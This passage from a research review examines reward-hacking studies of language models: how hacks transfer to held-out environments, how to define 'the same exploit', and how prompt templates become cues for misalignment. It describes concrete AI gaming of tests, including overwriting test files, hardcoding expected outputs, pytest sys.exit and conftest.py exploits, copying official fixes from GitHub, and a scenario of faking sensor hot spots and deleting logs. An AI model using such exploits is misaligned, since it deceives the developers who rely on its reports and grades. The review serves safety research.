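This did not become the dominant exploit, although Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training. GPT-OSS most often overwrote test code or data, or read the expected outputs and printed them. Kimi most often hardcoded the expected outputs. Some hacks were specific to particular tasks. For example, when a problem asked for a compression algorithm, a model could save the original data in a file and return a short string as the "compressed" version.

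The universal exploit may have stayed in the minority because the models found it late, when other hacks already earned most of the available reward and a broader one could add little. That would fit the earlier calculation, but the study doesn't test it. The study does show that researchers can vary almost everything about their tests and still leave one shared rule that a model can exploit.

### Uneven gains in held-out environments

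Yudelson and Ivanov then tested the trained models in environments the models hadn't seen in training. These included ImpossibleBench, School of Reward Hacks, a chess environment from Palisade Research in which a model can cheat against the program Stockfish, and several environments of their own. The trained models attempted hacks much more often than the untrained ones and succeeded more often. Yudelson and Ivanov report few rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

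The gains were largest in environments close to the training set, mainly coding, and in those where the scoring was fairly obvious. Elsewhere, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze environment, they rarely searched the file system for the reward function, which was easy to exploit, but when they did, they exploited it successfully. In a number-guessing environment, both models took the most highly rewarded action once they came across it, but they seldom explored enough to find it. They also did poorly in `log_hacks`, which resembled some of the training environments and where the researchers had expected them to succeed every time.

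One held-out environment tested whether a model would acquire more processors than its allowance to speed up a calculation. Hacking there rose steadily over training, but instead of acquiring extra processors, the model mostly did long calculations in advance and reused the results while the timer ran. Precomputing answers before a timer starts is also on the researchers' list of hacks from training, so the model may have reused a known exploit rather than discovered a new one.

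Yudelson and Ivanov infer from the uneven gains that the models learned a set of specific strategies, such as reading the test file and returning the expected output, along with a slight drive to use them. They argue that a general drive to seek reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever there was a reward to exploit.

That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a model with a general drive could still fail where it lacks the skill to find an exploit. The researchers acknowledge that limited capability may explain some of the shortfall, and that a slight penalty on long answers during training may have discouraged exploration. The maze is better evidence for the toolkit than `log_hacks` is, because the models could exploit the maze's reward function when they found it. They lacked persistence in looking for it, though the length penalty could explain that too.

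Hacking also rose on the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks, which suggests a broader tendency to hack. An exploit that replaces bash or overwrites a test file can't explain hacks in ordinary text tasks, so the models must have learned something that applies beyond the training harnesses. But Yudelson and Ivanov don't split their results by whether a training exploit would still work in each held-out environment, so the results don't show how much of the overall gain came from reusing those exploits.

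The models showed almost no emergent misalignment, scoring close to zero on six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, except that Kimi sometimes failed a test of disrupting a monitoring system, both before and after training. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training that reward hacking was unacceptable, so that every hack would be an act of disobedience. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, with almost no effect on the misalignment tests. Both models were capable of becoming misaligned, since supervised fine-tuning on insecure code made them so.

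One hypothesis connects this result to the toolkit. A model that learns a few universal hacks may come to treat cheating as part of its character, while a model that needs many different hacks may just learn them as separate techniques. Yudelson and Ivanov call this explanation somewhat post hoc and say it is hard to distinguish from insufficient training.

The researchers have other reservations about the study. Almost all the training environments involved software engineering, so the strategies may work best on software. They may also have used too little training, or too few runs and settings. Kimi was harder to train than GPT-OSS and never learned to hack SWE-Fixer, one of the adapted coding environments. Near the end of its run, GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens in a small fraction of attempts. The researchers discarded that part of the run, but the problem may have affected earlier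 versions of the model in subtler ways. They have kept the full environment code private to avoid releasing a training set for misbehaviour. Other researchers must therefore ask for access to check which grading components the environments share.

### One defect in 60 environments

Environments can share a weakness without anyone planning it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments, ranging from software to finance and medicine. They audited the model's attempts every one to three days and found that 60 of the environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model. The answer appeared most often in the feedback on an attempt, in the metadata of a tool's result, or in an error message.

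Choosing held-out environments at random offers little protection when a defect is this common. If a researcher had picked ten of the 147 environments at random, about four would have had the defect on average, and fewer than 1% of such selections would have had none. However, the defect didn't always allow the same exploit. Some environments revealed the answer or the scoring rubric, while others, such as SWE-rebench V2, only listed the names of hidden tests and whether each had passed. A model that has learned to search error messages for answers would gain much more from the first kind.

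The environments also shared infrastructure. Agents worked with administrator rights inside a sandbox where they could rewrite almost any file, including the system's own programs. GPT-OSS needed this kind of access to replace bash in Yudelson and Ivanov's study. Zarov and colleagues therefore use a server outside the sandbox to compare the important files with an earlier record, so that the agents can't change the result. They made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories and also changed the software that the environments share.

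After some fixes, agents switched to another exploit. In OpenSWE, a set of bug-repair tasks, agents could find the official repair in the project's Git history, as in *Maco-RL*. After the researchers removed the history, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the project or its repair from GitHub instead. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the others. Downloads also accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores in SWE-rebench V2. If a transfer study trained on one of these environments and tested on the other, the two could still share the download exploit even with the Git history removed from both.

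## The same exploit in different tasks

Downloading the official repair from GitHub is clearly the same exploit in OpenSWE as in SWE-rebench V2. Other pairs are harder to judge. Suppose a model learns to overwrite the tests in training, then copies the expected answers from the tests into its program on the held-out tasks. Whether the second exploit is new depends on how similar two exploits must be to count as the same, so a study that claims to test new exploits needs to define that standard.

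### Four levels of sameness

The narrowest standard counts two exploits as the same only if their text is identical, which is too strict for most purposes. Khalifa and colleagues print a solution that Qwen3-8B wrote for `sum_squares`, a HumanEval exercise. It returns 6 for the list [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 for everything else, because those two lists were in the visible tests. Hardcoding the answers to another exercise's visible tests would be the same exploit, but the text would differ.

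A broader standard counts two exploits as the same if they use the same technique. Hardcoding the expected outputs is then one exploit, whatever the values are, and editing the test file is another. EvilGenie, by Gabor and colleagues, separates these two, and one of its detectors checks only for edits to test files.

Two exploits can use different techniques but depend on the same weakness in the environment. An exploit family is a group of exploits that share both the technique and the weakness. Under the broadest standard, exploits count as the same if they share an abstract strategy, such as making the grader report success without solving the task.

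Two exploits from Beigi and colleagues' pytest environment show how much the choice matters. One calls `sys.exit` to end the test process early with a success signal. The other adds a `conftest.py` configuration file that changes the reported results. Suppose a study trains a model on the `sys.exit` exploit and tests it on the `conftest.py` one.

| Standard | How the two exploits compare | Is the test exploit held out? |
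|---|---|---|
| Identical text | A function call and a separate configuration file | Yes |
| Technique | Ending the process and rewriting the results | Yes |
| Weakness | Pytest runs code that the model wrote, in the process that judges it | No |
| Abstract strategy | Producing a pass without a solution | No |

The discovery claim, that the model finds exploits it did not learn in training, requires at least a new technique. The general claim also requires a new weakness, because a model that has learned that pytest trusts submitted code might find several ways to abuse that trust without looking for flaws in any other grader. All reward hacks share the strategy of obtaining proxy reward without true reward, so an overlap in strategy alone isn't leakage.

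The level of weakness is the most useful of the four and the hardest to apply, because the number of weaknesses depends on how one describes the flaw. One could count pytest's reliance on the exit status and its loading of configuration files from the model's folder as two weaknesses, or count them as one because the submission and the tests share a process. A workable rule is to ask whether a single repair would stop both exploits. Hu and colleagues' strict grader, which doesn't use pytest, would stop both. But in one experiment Beigi and colleagues closed the `sys.exit` exploit and left the `conftest.py` exploit open, so the answer can depend on the repair, and a study that relies on this rule should specify which one it means.

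### Thirteen unseen exploit types

EleutherAI built djinn, a library for studying how reward hacking emerges. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own deliberately flawed grader, plus one secure grader for comparison. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. Others are hard for open models to find. In one of these, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program, so the program can change those inputs to a case with a known answer.

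According to the documentation for EleutherAI's *Djinn* library (2025), each flawed grader should accept the honest solution and its own type of exploit but reject the other types, and an automatic check tests this. If the check works, a model can't score on a new type just by repeating an exploit it learned on an old one. A random split of problems doesn't offer this protection. The separation isn't perfect, though, and the documentation includes instructions for developers to read through successful hacks for unintended exploits and then revise the graders.

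In the transfer experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned models for ten passes over 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to. Without being asked, Qwen found under 5% and GPT-OSS about 25%. The two models were about equally good at finding new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them more readily.

It is less clear how new the 13 test types were. The types named in the documentation include `process_exit` and `test_skipping`. Judging by their names, both prevent some of the tests from running. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, the technique in the test set was new but may have exploited the same weakness. The automatic check would not catch this, because it tests whether an old exploit works on a new grader, not whether knowing the old exploit makes the new one easier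 to find.

The averages could also hide this kind of overlap. A model that averages 35% across 13 types might find four or five close relatives of the training exploits every time and the rest never, or it might find every type about a third of the time. The second pattern would be much better evidence of discovery. EleutherAI concludes from the rates by type that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were exceptions. For example, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find a type called "mock functionality replacement" only after fine-tuning, which is better evidence of discovery than the 35% average.

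Another type depends on inadequate test coverage, so unintentional bugs can count as hacks. Qwen 3 4B, which EleutherAI judged too weak to study further, scored well on it because its bugs counted as hacks.

A bigger problem for the general claim is that all 26 types share a cue. EleutherAI put a hint in every problem description, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, so that a model could in principle deduce the exploit. This was a sensible choice, because without hints a model could find some of the exploits only by luck. But fine-tuning may have taught the models to search the description for a stray log line that reveals a flaw in the grader. That habit would work on new techniques and new weaknesses, but not in an environment without hints. The experiment therefore supports the discovery claim only for problems written in djinn's style. Testing the same models on the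 13 types with the hints removed would show how much the models depend on hints, at least for the types that a model can find by trial and error.

### From rewriting the check to copying the answers

Khalifa and colleagues make a stronger claim about Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model returns one file with its solution and another with the test. They argue that their models learned a disposition to exploit the grader rather than any specific technique.

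After fine-tuning on the data with 1.2% hacks, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on 4,000 new Countdown problems, with a reward for passing the test and a small one for correct formatting. The susceptible models began to hack within 100 steps. To test whether the proportion of hacks mattered, the researchers also built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking in about 80% of cases with all three sets, but reached that rate sooner when the proportion was higher. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 45% to 52% with the other two.

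On HumanEval, the rate of flagged solutions rose from 0.03 to 0.38 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.04 to 0.41 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3-8B's rate was 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. On LeetCodeDataset, a harder set of programming problems, the rates were lower, at 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.10 for the other two models. The argument that the models acquired a disposition depends on the exploit having changed, from rewriting the check in training to hardcoding answers on HumanEval.

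The difference may be smaller than it looks, partly because of how the researchers measured it. The HumanEval prompt reuses much of the Countdown-Code prompt. Both present files called `solution.py` and `test.py`, ask for edited versions of both, and state that the model will be rewarded only if the test passes. A reused format can trigger a learned behaviour by itself. The model could also still return a rewritten `test.py` on HumanEval, but the judge model looked only for copied test values and fixed return values. If the researchers ran their own copy of the tests, a model that only rewrote the test would have failed and dropped out of the count. If they ran the model's copy, it would have passed, and the judge would have had to classify it without instructions for that case. Either way, the results would not have shown a separate rate for rewriting the test. Comparing each returned `test.py`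 with the original, as the researchers did on Countdown-Code, would show how often the models still tried this.

The printed examples also make the two exploits look similar. One HumanEval exercise asks for the largest number below $n$ that divides $n$. The visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the expected answer was 1 each time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returns 1, with the comment "We override the implementation to make the test pass". In a printed Countdown-Code attempt, the same model had replaced the body of the check with `return True` and a comment beginning with "Override". Both times, the model replaced a function's real work with a constant. The function was part of the solution in HumanEval and part of the tests in Countdown-Code, so the model exploited a new weakness in HumanEval, but arguably with the same technique.

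Qwen3-8B's solution to `sum_squares` is better evidence for the researchers' reading. It lists particular inputs with their outputs, a method with no obvious counterpart in the training exploits.

The results on LeetCodeDataset may support the same conclusion. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the harder problems, which they think make hacks harder to carry out. This is an odd explanation for hardcoding, because copying three expected outputs takes no more skill when the problem is hard, and a model that can't solve the problem has more reason to do it. But a function that returns a constant passes only if all the visible tests have the same answer. That is probably more common among HumanEval's short exercises, many of which have simple answers. If most of the flagged solutions were constants, we would expect lower rates on LeetCodeDataset.

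Both settings also have visible tests, so a model following the narrower rule of working on the tests whenever they are visible could hack in both.

### Could the denominator explain the rise?

Because Khalifa and colleagues count hacks as a share of passing solutions, their rate would also rise if training made the model worse at honest programming. A short calculation shows how much worse it would have to get. If $H$ is the number of hacks and $G$ the number of other passing solutions, the reported rate is $r = H/(H+G)$, so

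$$\frac{H}{G} = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this ratio rose from about 0.03 to 0.61, a factor of 20. If the number of hacks had stayed the same, the number of other passing solutions would have had to fall by 95% to produce this rise. If it had fallen by half, the model would still have hacked ten times as often as before. So unless the training almost destroyed the model's ability to write short Python functions, a drop in other passing solutions explains only part of the rise. Calculating how much it explains would require the pass rates on HumanEval.

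The judge's mistakes are also unlikely to explain the difference between 0.03 and 0.38. Khalifa and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators and found moderate to substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81). Errors on that scale make the exact rates uncertain, but they would have to be heavily skewed in one direction to produce such a large difference.

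### What the penalty changed

Another test varied the penalty for hacking. An honest solution still earned 1 and a failed attempt 0, but a hack earned $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. As the penalty increased, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked less on both sets of held-out problems. Its HumanEval rate, 0.38 without a penalty, was 0.15 with the largest one, and its LeetCodeDataset rate dropped from 0.14 to 0.03.

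This is good evidence that rewarding hacks on Countdown-Code caused much of the hacking elsewhere, because only the penalty changed. It is weaker evidence of what the model had learned, because the penalty applied to any tampering with either file and so would have discouraged a general disposition to hack and a habit of returning constants about equally. Penalised models also kept improving at the honest task. If that improvement carried over to HumanEval, it would have lowered the conditional rate further without changing how often the model hacked.

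Even with the largest penalty, a hack still earned 0.25, which is more than the model would get for failing a problem it can't solve. That may be one reason why the rate on HumanEval stayed well above its original 0.03.

Separating a disposition from a technique requires varying the training exploit while keeping the total amount of hacking about the same. Khalifa and colleagues already have a suitable model, a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that learned to hack by changing the target number and never rewrote the check, but it was not one of the three models they tested on HumanEval. If it also began to hardcode answers there, a habit of replacing functions with constants could not explain it, and the case for a disposition would be much stronger. Their model trained on fine-tuning data without hacks, which solved about 78% of Countdown problems honestly, would be a useful control.

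In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation prompting, which means they told the model about the loophole in the training prompt and removed that instruction before testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in almost every attempt with the instruction and almost never without it, even on Countdown problems. The researchers conclude that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised. A high hacking rate in training therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model will do elsewhere.

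### Blocking two exploits out of three

In the Countdown-Code study, the exploit changed because the researchers moved the model to a different environment. Beigi and colleagues instead kept the same environment and patched some of its exploits. They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with three exploit families open: `sys.exit`, `conftest.py` and an object that compares as equal to everything. After about 180 steps, when the model was hacking in roughly 40% of attempts, they made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward. For three of the copies, they patched two of the families and left one open.

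Each copy moved to the exploit that still worked. Sixty steps later, the copy that could use only the always-equal object used it in 61% of attempts. The rate was 54% for `conftest.py` and 49% for `sys.exit`. In each copy, the open family made up 85% to 91% of all hacks.

This shows that the model was not tied to one technique. It may not have discovered anything new, though, because it may already have practised all three exploits. The speed of the change suggests that it had. Starting from the untrained model, hacking took about 164 steps to become sustained, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations. Another copy trained for 80 steps on the complete tests, which reduced its hacking to 3%. When the flawed reward returned, that copy reached the same threshold in only 22 steps. Old exploits come back quickly, and the copies with one open family behaved much as expected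 if they were returning to old exploits. The share of each family at step 180 would show how much the model had already practised each one.

Beigi and colleagues offer one sign that the model was doing more than drifting towards whatever earned reward. At intervals they showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each would pass and why, and two judge models scored how well the model explained the exploit. In the three copies, the scores for the open family rose 12 to 17 steps before the hacking did. A model might show this pattern whether it was working out a new exploit or recalling an old one.

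A stricter version of the experiment would open only one family at first, then close it and open another that had never earned the model any reward. The 164 steps would be the baseline. If a hack-trained model learned the new family in, say, 40 steps, something it learned from the old one must have carried over, whereas needing about 164 would mean that nothing useful had. Closing all three families would be stricter still, since any further hack would have to be new. Beigi and colleagues trained a copy that way. When asked, it could still recognise and explain the old exploits about as well as before, but they don't describe it finding a new one.

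The researchers also looked for similarities in how the model represents the three exploit families. They averaged its internal activations separately over solutions whose exploit it had explained well and those whose exploit it had explained badly, then used the difference between the averages as a detector. The detector reached an AUC of 0.85 on held-out examples and 0.81 on exploit families that they had left out when building it. The model seems to represent the three exploits similarly, even though their code looks nothing alike.

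That similarity fits the general claim that the model represents the idea of passing without solving the task. But it fits equally well with a much narrower claim, that the model represents interference with pytest. All three families attack pytest, so the detector's results can't distinguish the two claims. Testing the detector on hacks outside pytest, such as flattering a judge model, might show which is right.

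### Exploits with only a strategy in common

To rule out a shared weakness, researchers have to take the training and test exploits from very different environments. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* approaches this with 8,993 model-written scenarios, each with its own commands and its own way to cheat. In one of them, the model pilots a drone through a burnt warehouse and earns a point for every hot spot in its infrared images. It can create hot spots with an onboard welding torch and then delete the torch from the flight log, the only evidence the compliance scan checks. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on hacks that cause minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking on scenarios with serious harm from 28% to 78%.

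The exploits differ in text, and often in technique, from one scenario to the next. But the study divides the scenarios by the harm that a hack causes, so the same exploit can appear in both training and held-out scenarios, as it can with a random split. A minor-harm scenario can reward the same trick as the drone scenario, creating more of whatever the grader counts, with something harmless in place of fires. The experiment is a good test of whether a model that has learned to cheat will also do it when the consequences are worse, but not of whether cheating transfers to new exploits. A second comparison is a better test of that, because the held-out hacks need at least one step that the training hacks did not, such as deleting a log entry. Fine-tuning only on scenarios without oversight raised successful hacking from 23% to 50% on scenarios where the model also had to avoid detection.

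The researchers warn that the scenarios have similar structures. Every prompt explains how the grader calculates the reward and which evidence it ignores, so a model can find the exploit by comparing the two. As with the hints in djinn, the fine-tuned model may have learned where to look in the prompt.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports transfer between code gaming and sycophancy, two exploits that share much less. A model games the coding tasks by hardcoding outputs or manipulating the tests. It counts as sycophantic if it abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. No single fix to a grader would stop both. Even so, training on code gaming raised sycophancy by 22.5 percentage points, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming by 24.1 points.

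The paper also reports on a model trained to write needlessly long answers, and the results are hard to explain by a shared exploit. The paper's detectors transfer well between long answers and sycophancy but poorly between either of them and code gaming. If shared features drove the transfer of hacking, training on long answers should have raised sycophancy the most. Instead, sycophancy rose only from 36.2% to 41.8%, while code gaming rose from 4.2% to 22.6%.

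Another problem with the experiment is that it rewarded models both for high scores and for fooling a detector that learned alongside them. Ordinary coding models are not rewarded for fooling a detector, and this training might itself produce broader misbehaviour. The sycophancy measure can also change for reasons unrelated to cheating. Heavy training on an unrelated reward could make a model less sure of its answers, and it would then give them up more easily when a user objects.

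This is worth checking because the transfer is large. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the flawed reward for sycophancy raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 71.8%. Training on code gaming, with no reward for sycophancy, produced almost two-thirds of that increase. Either the two kinds of hacking have a great deal in common inside the model, or much of the increase came from the extra training. The paper can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares its hack-trained models with the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A control model given the same amount of training on code, but with the exploits closed, would help separate them. If the control's sycophancy also rose by about 20 points, little of the increase could be attributed to transfer of hacking.

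## Shared prompt templates

Environments with unrelated exploits can still look alike to the model if they share a prompt template, as Countdown-Code and HumanEval partly did in the study by Khalifa and colleagues. A model trained with one template may learn to cheat whenever a prompt looks like its training prompts. The template then acts as a cue, a feature of the prompt that triggers a behaviour without being a reason for it.

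If the held-out environments use the training template, a model's habit that depends on the template will appear in all of them and look like a general tendency. If they use a different template, the habit may not appear, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the model learned nothing or that their safety measure worked.

### How a template becomes a cue

Fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answer more likely given the whole prompt, including the template's fixed wording. If every training prompt that leads to a hack contains the same two sentences of instructions, "cheat when the grader is weak" and "cheat when those two sentences appear" fit the data equally well, and the model can learn some of each.

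Suppose training raises the hacking rate by $u$ on any prompt and by a further $c$ when the training template is present. The measured transfer is then

$$T_{\text{same template}} = u + c, \qquad T_{\text{new template}} = u$$

The general claim is about $u$, but a study that reuses the training template measures $u + c$ and can't separate the two terms. Using a new template isolates $u$ but misses $c$, which is a problem if users will write prompts that resemble the training ones.

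Developers create cues like this unintentionally when they fine-tune a pretrained model on many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own layout and phrasing. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied the effects in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its fine-tuning data. One mathematics dataset made up 6.8% of the examples. About 23% of its prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its answers used sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it may make up sympy's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

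The researchers also tested a whole prompt layout. Some of Tülu 3's training data taught it to extract information from text, with prompts that used phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and asked for a yes or no. They rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed on the same rewritten questions, so the new layout had not simply made them harder.

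To test whether the training data caused such habits, Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered versions of it. About 250 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples correct users whose questions assume something false, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the 250 examples reduced these false denials, and so did adding questions about real inventors with correct answers. Removing a larger dataset that taught the model to push back against users also reduced them, so the 250 examples weren't the only cause.

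Putting other text before the question weakened the habit, even when that text was more examples of the model correcting a user. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the format only at the start of a conversation. In a transfer study, a long preamble in the held-out environments could similarly hide a hack, even if the rest of the template matched the one used in training.

### The Python-string experiment

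*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether much worse behaviour can also depend on a cue. The starting dataset shows an assistant writing Python code with security holes and not mentioning them. Models fine-tuned on this data alone become emergently misaligned, giving harmful advice and endorsing extreme views in conversations unrelated to code.

The researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mix. They asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or which historical figures to invite to dinner. They sampled 100 answers to each question and trained at least three models per mix to average out chance differences between runs.

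The test had two versions. The standard version contained only the question. The other added a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, even though the questions still had nothing to do with code.

| Model | Python string, 20% insecure code | Python string, 90% insecure code | Standard test, every mix up to 90% |
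|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 25.0% | Below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | Below 2.1% |

The numbers are the share of misaligned answers. The model misbehaved across topics, but almost only in one format. Someone who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the harmless conversations had prevented emergent misalignment. With only the Python-string test, they might have concluded that the model misbehaved everywhere, because it gave misaligned answers about dinner parties, marriage and ruling the world.

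For GPT-4o, the cue was nearly as strong with 20% insecure code as with 90%, and even 5% produced some misaligned answers in the Python-string test. Individual questions also showed odd patterns that are not visible in the averages. For example, when the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, the share of misaligned answers sometimes fell as they added insecure code. They trained six models at three of the proportions and found that chance did not explain the difference.

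Results for DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and a dataset of bad security advice. The cue for the security advice was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

### Fish recipes

The subject of a request can also be a cue, even without a shared template. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. The requests and answers otherwise had the same form, so only the subject distinguished the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

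They then wrote a maritime version of each of the eight questions. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% when asked about guests for a seafood dinner party and 8.7% when asked about being bored on a fishing trip. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these three questions. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, and did so more often as the proportion rose.

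These rates are much lower than in the Python-string experiment, and the maritime questions differ slightly from the ordinary ones. But the pairs show that rewriting a template may not remove every cue. Held-out coding tasks with entirely new wording still involve code, and a model may have learned to cheat in response to code.

### After 10,000 harmless examples

Mixing harmless data into training is one way to prevent emergent misalignment. A developer who discovers the problem after training might instead train the model further on harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues did this with models trained only on insecure code, fine-tuning them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations.

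After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. In the Python-string test, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, but this is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 per question from each of three models, on eight questions). GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers, so the cue still seems to have had a small effect. In one of the models, all the clear cases came from two of the eight questions. The result is therefore much weaker than the one for mixed data. DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some cued misalignment, even after about 43,000 harmless conversations.

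The two treatments may leave different amounts of cued behaviour because a mix gives the model both kinds of example at once, so learning to tell insecure code from ordinary conversation helps it imitate both. A model trained first on insecure code and then on conversation has less need to tell them apart. Dubiński and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it is compatible with their account of fine-tuning. They suggest that a model fits its training data partly by changing its behaviour everywhere and partly by changing it only in certain contexts, and that harmless data mainly undoes the change that applies everywhere.

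### Cues that researchers didn't expect

The cue was broader than the exact Python-string instruction. Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers put a question inside a web application template, asked the model to fill in a Python variable, or said that the user was a professional Python programmer. The note about the programmer had a smaller effect on GPT-4o than the templates. A transfer study that replaces one coding template with another could therefore leave much of the cue in place.

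Some models trained with one system prompt also responded to a prompt with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography. A system prompt during training instructed the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The researchers then asked the trained models for their names, keeping a formatting instruction from the Hitler examples. Nine of the ten models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the system prompt, but did so almost every time with it. They also claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates when the prompt instructed them never to adopt unexpected characters.

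The rates varied greatly between training runs. A different training prompt produced a much narrower cue, and only that prompt or close paraphrases triggered the behaviour. A researcher can't reliably predict how similar a prompt must be to trigger it.

Control models help show that such prompts don't cause misalignment by themselves. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on requests for insecure code that gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. It behaved well in the standard test but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test's eight questions came with similar classroom wording. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o showed no comparable effect, with a rate of 0.3%, so the strength of a cue can also depend on the model.

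### One sentence in the system prompt

Even neutral wording can change the result. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) calls a behaviour conditionalized to a pattern when fine-tuning makes it much stronger in prompts with that pattern than in varied prompts without it. One of the post's seven experimental setups uses the School of Reward Hacks dataset. In one example, a user asks for a glossary of financial terms and says that more terms will earn a better evaluation. The assistant pads the list with near-duplicates such as "Asset" and "Financial Asset".

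All the tests in this setup used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Some models were trained with the same prompt. Others were trained with the default prompt for Qwen models, which adds that the model is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. Training with that extra sentence substantially lowered the measured emergent misalignment. Irrelevant training prompts, such as one telling the model that it was a perfume designer in New York, also lowered it somewhat.

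Researchers who introduce a new system prompt along with a safety measure could credit the measure with an improvement that came from the prompt change. The post reports signs of this problem in published work on inoculation prompting. In the reward-hacking setup, most of the apparent protection against emergent misalignment disappeared when many paraphrases replaced the fixed training request for bad behaviour. The paraphrases may have prevented the model from associating its behaviour with one exact wording, although they may also have weakened the real effect of inoculation.

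Most conditions had a single training run, and the pattern didn't appear in every setup. When the researchers taught a model to write in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant training prompts made both habits generalize better to new conversations. A fixed prompt therefore doesn't always become a cue, and a change in wording can raise or lower a measured rate.

Varying the text of the system prompt may not remove the cue completely. According to the post, a model trained with many different system prompts can still behave differently when tested without one, because the markers that open and close the system prompt appeared in every training example.

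### From misalignment to reward hacking

Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and measured misaligned answers, not reward hacking. Their percentages can't be used to predict how often a model will hack in a new environment, because a model can express a misaligned opinion in any conversation but can hack only when the grader has a weakness it can exploit.

The same problem of interpretation applies to hacking as much as to misalignment. Fine-tuning can make a behaviour depend on wording that has no logical connection to it, so a low rate without the training template doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent. Testing only with the template doesn't show how general the behaviour is, even if the rate is high. It is much less certain how strong the effect is for hacking.

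The most direct evidence is Khalifa and colleagues' inoculation experiment, in which hacking learned through reinforcement learning nearly vanished without the training instruction. But that instruction was to exploit the loophole, so the models may have just been following it. A neutral template, such as a standard list of files, contains no such instruction, and its effect could be much smaller.

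The evidence from the School of Reward Hacks dataset is also mixed. A reader commented that irrelevant prompts had reduced misalignment more than they reduced hacking. One of the post's authors suggested that changing the prompt may affect behaviour that appears directly in the training data less than behaviour that only follows from it. If so, template cues would distort measurements of emergent misalignment more than measurements of hacking, and might affect hacks in very different environments more than hacks close to the training tasks.

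Reinforcement learning may also produce weaker cues than imitation, because the model learns from answers it generated itself. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, some written by GPT-4.1 and others by Qwen3-32B. When tested with the exact training prompt, the model trained on its own answers showed 11.6% misalignment, compared with 21.6% for the one trained on Qwen's. The first model also gave no misaligned answers under a similar prompt or one with the opposite meaning. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not produce the same improvement.

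Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt was 18.4% in an experiment without reasoning and 3.1% when the model learned from full reasoning traces. Many reward-hacking studies train models that reason before answering, so their cues could be weaker too. But a weaker cue may be no easier to find, because if only the exact training prompt sets off the hacking, a test with slightly different wording will miss it.

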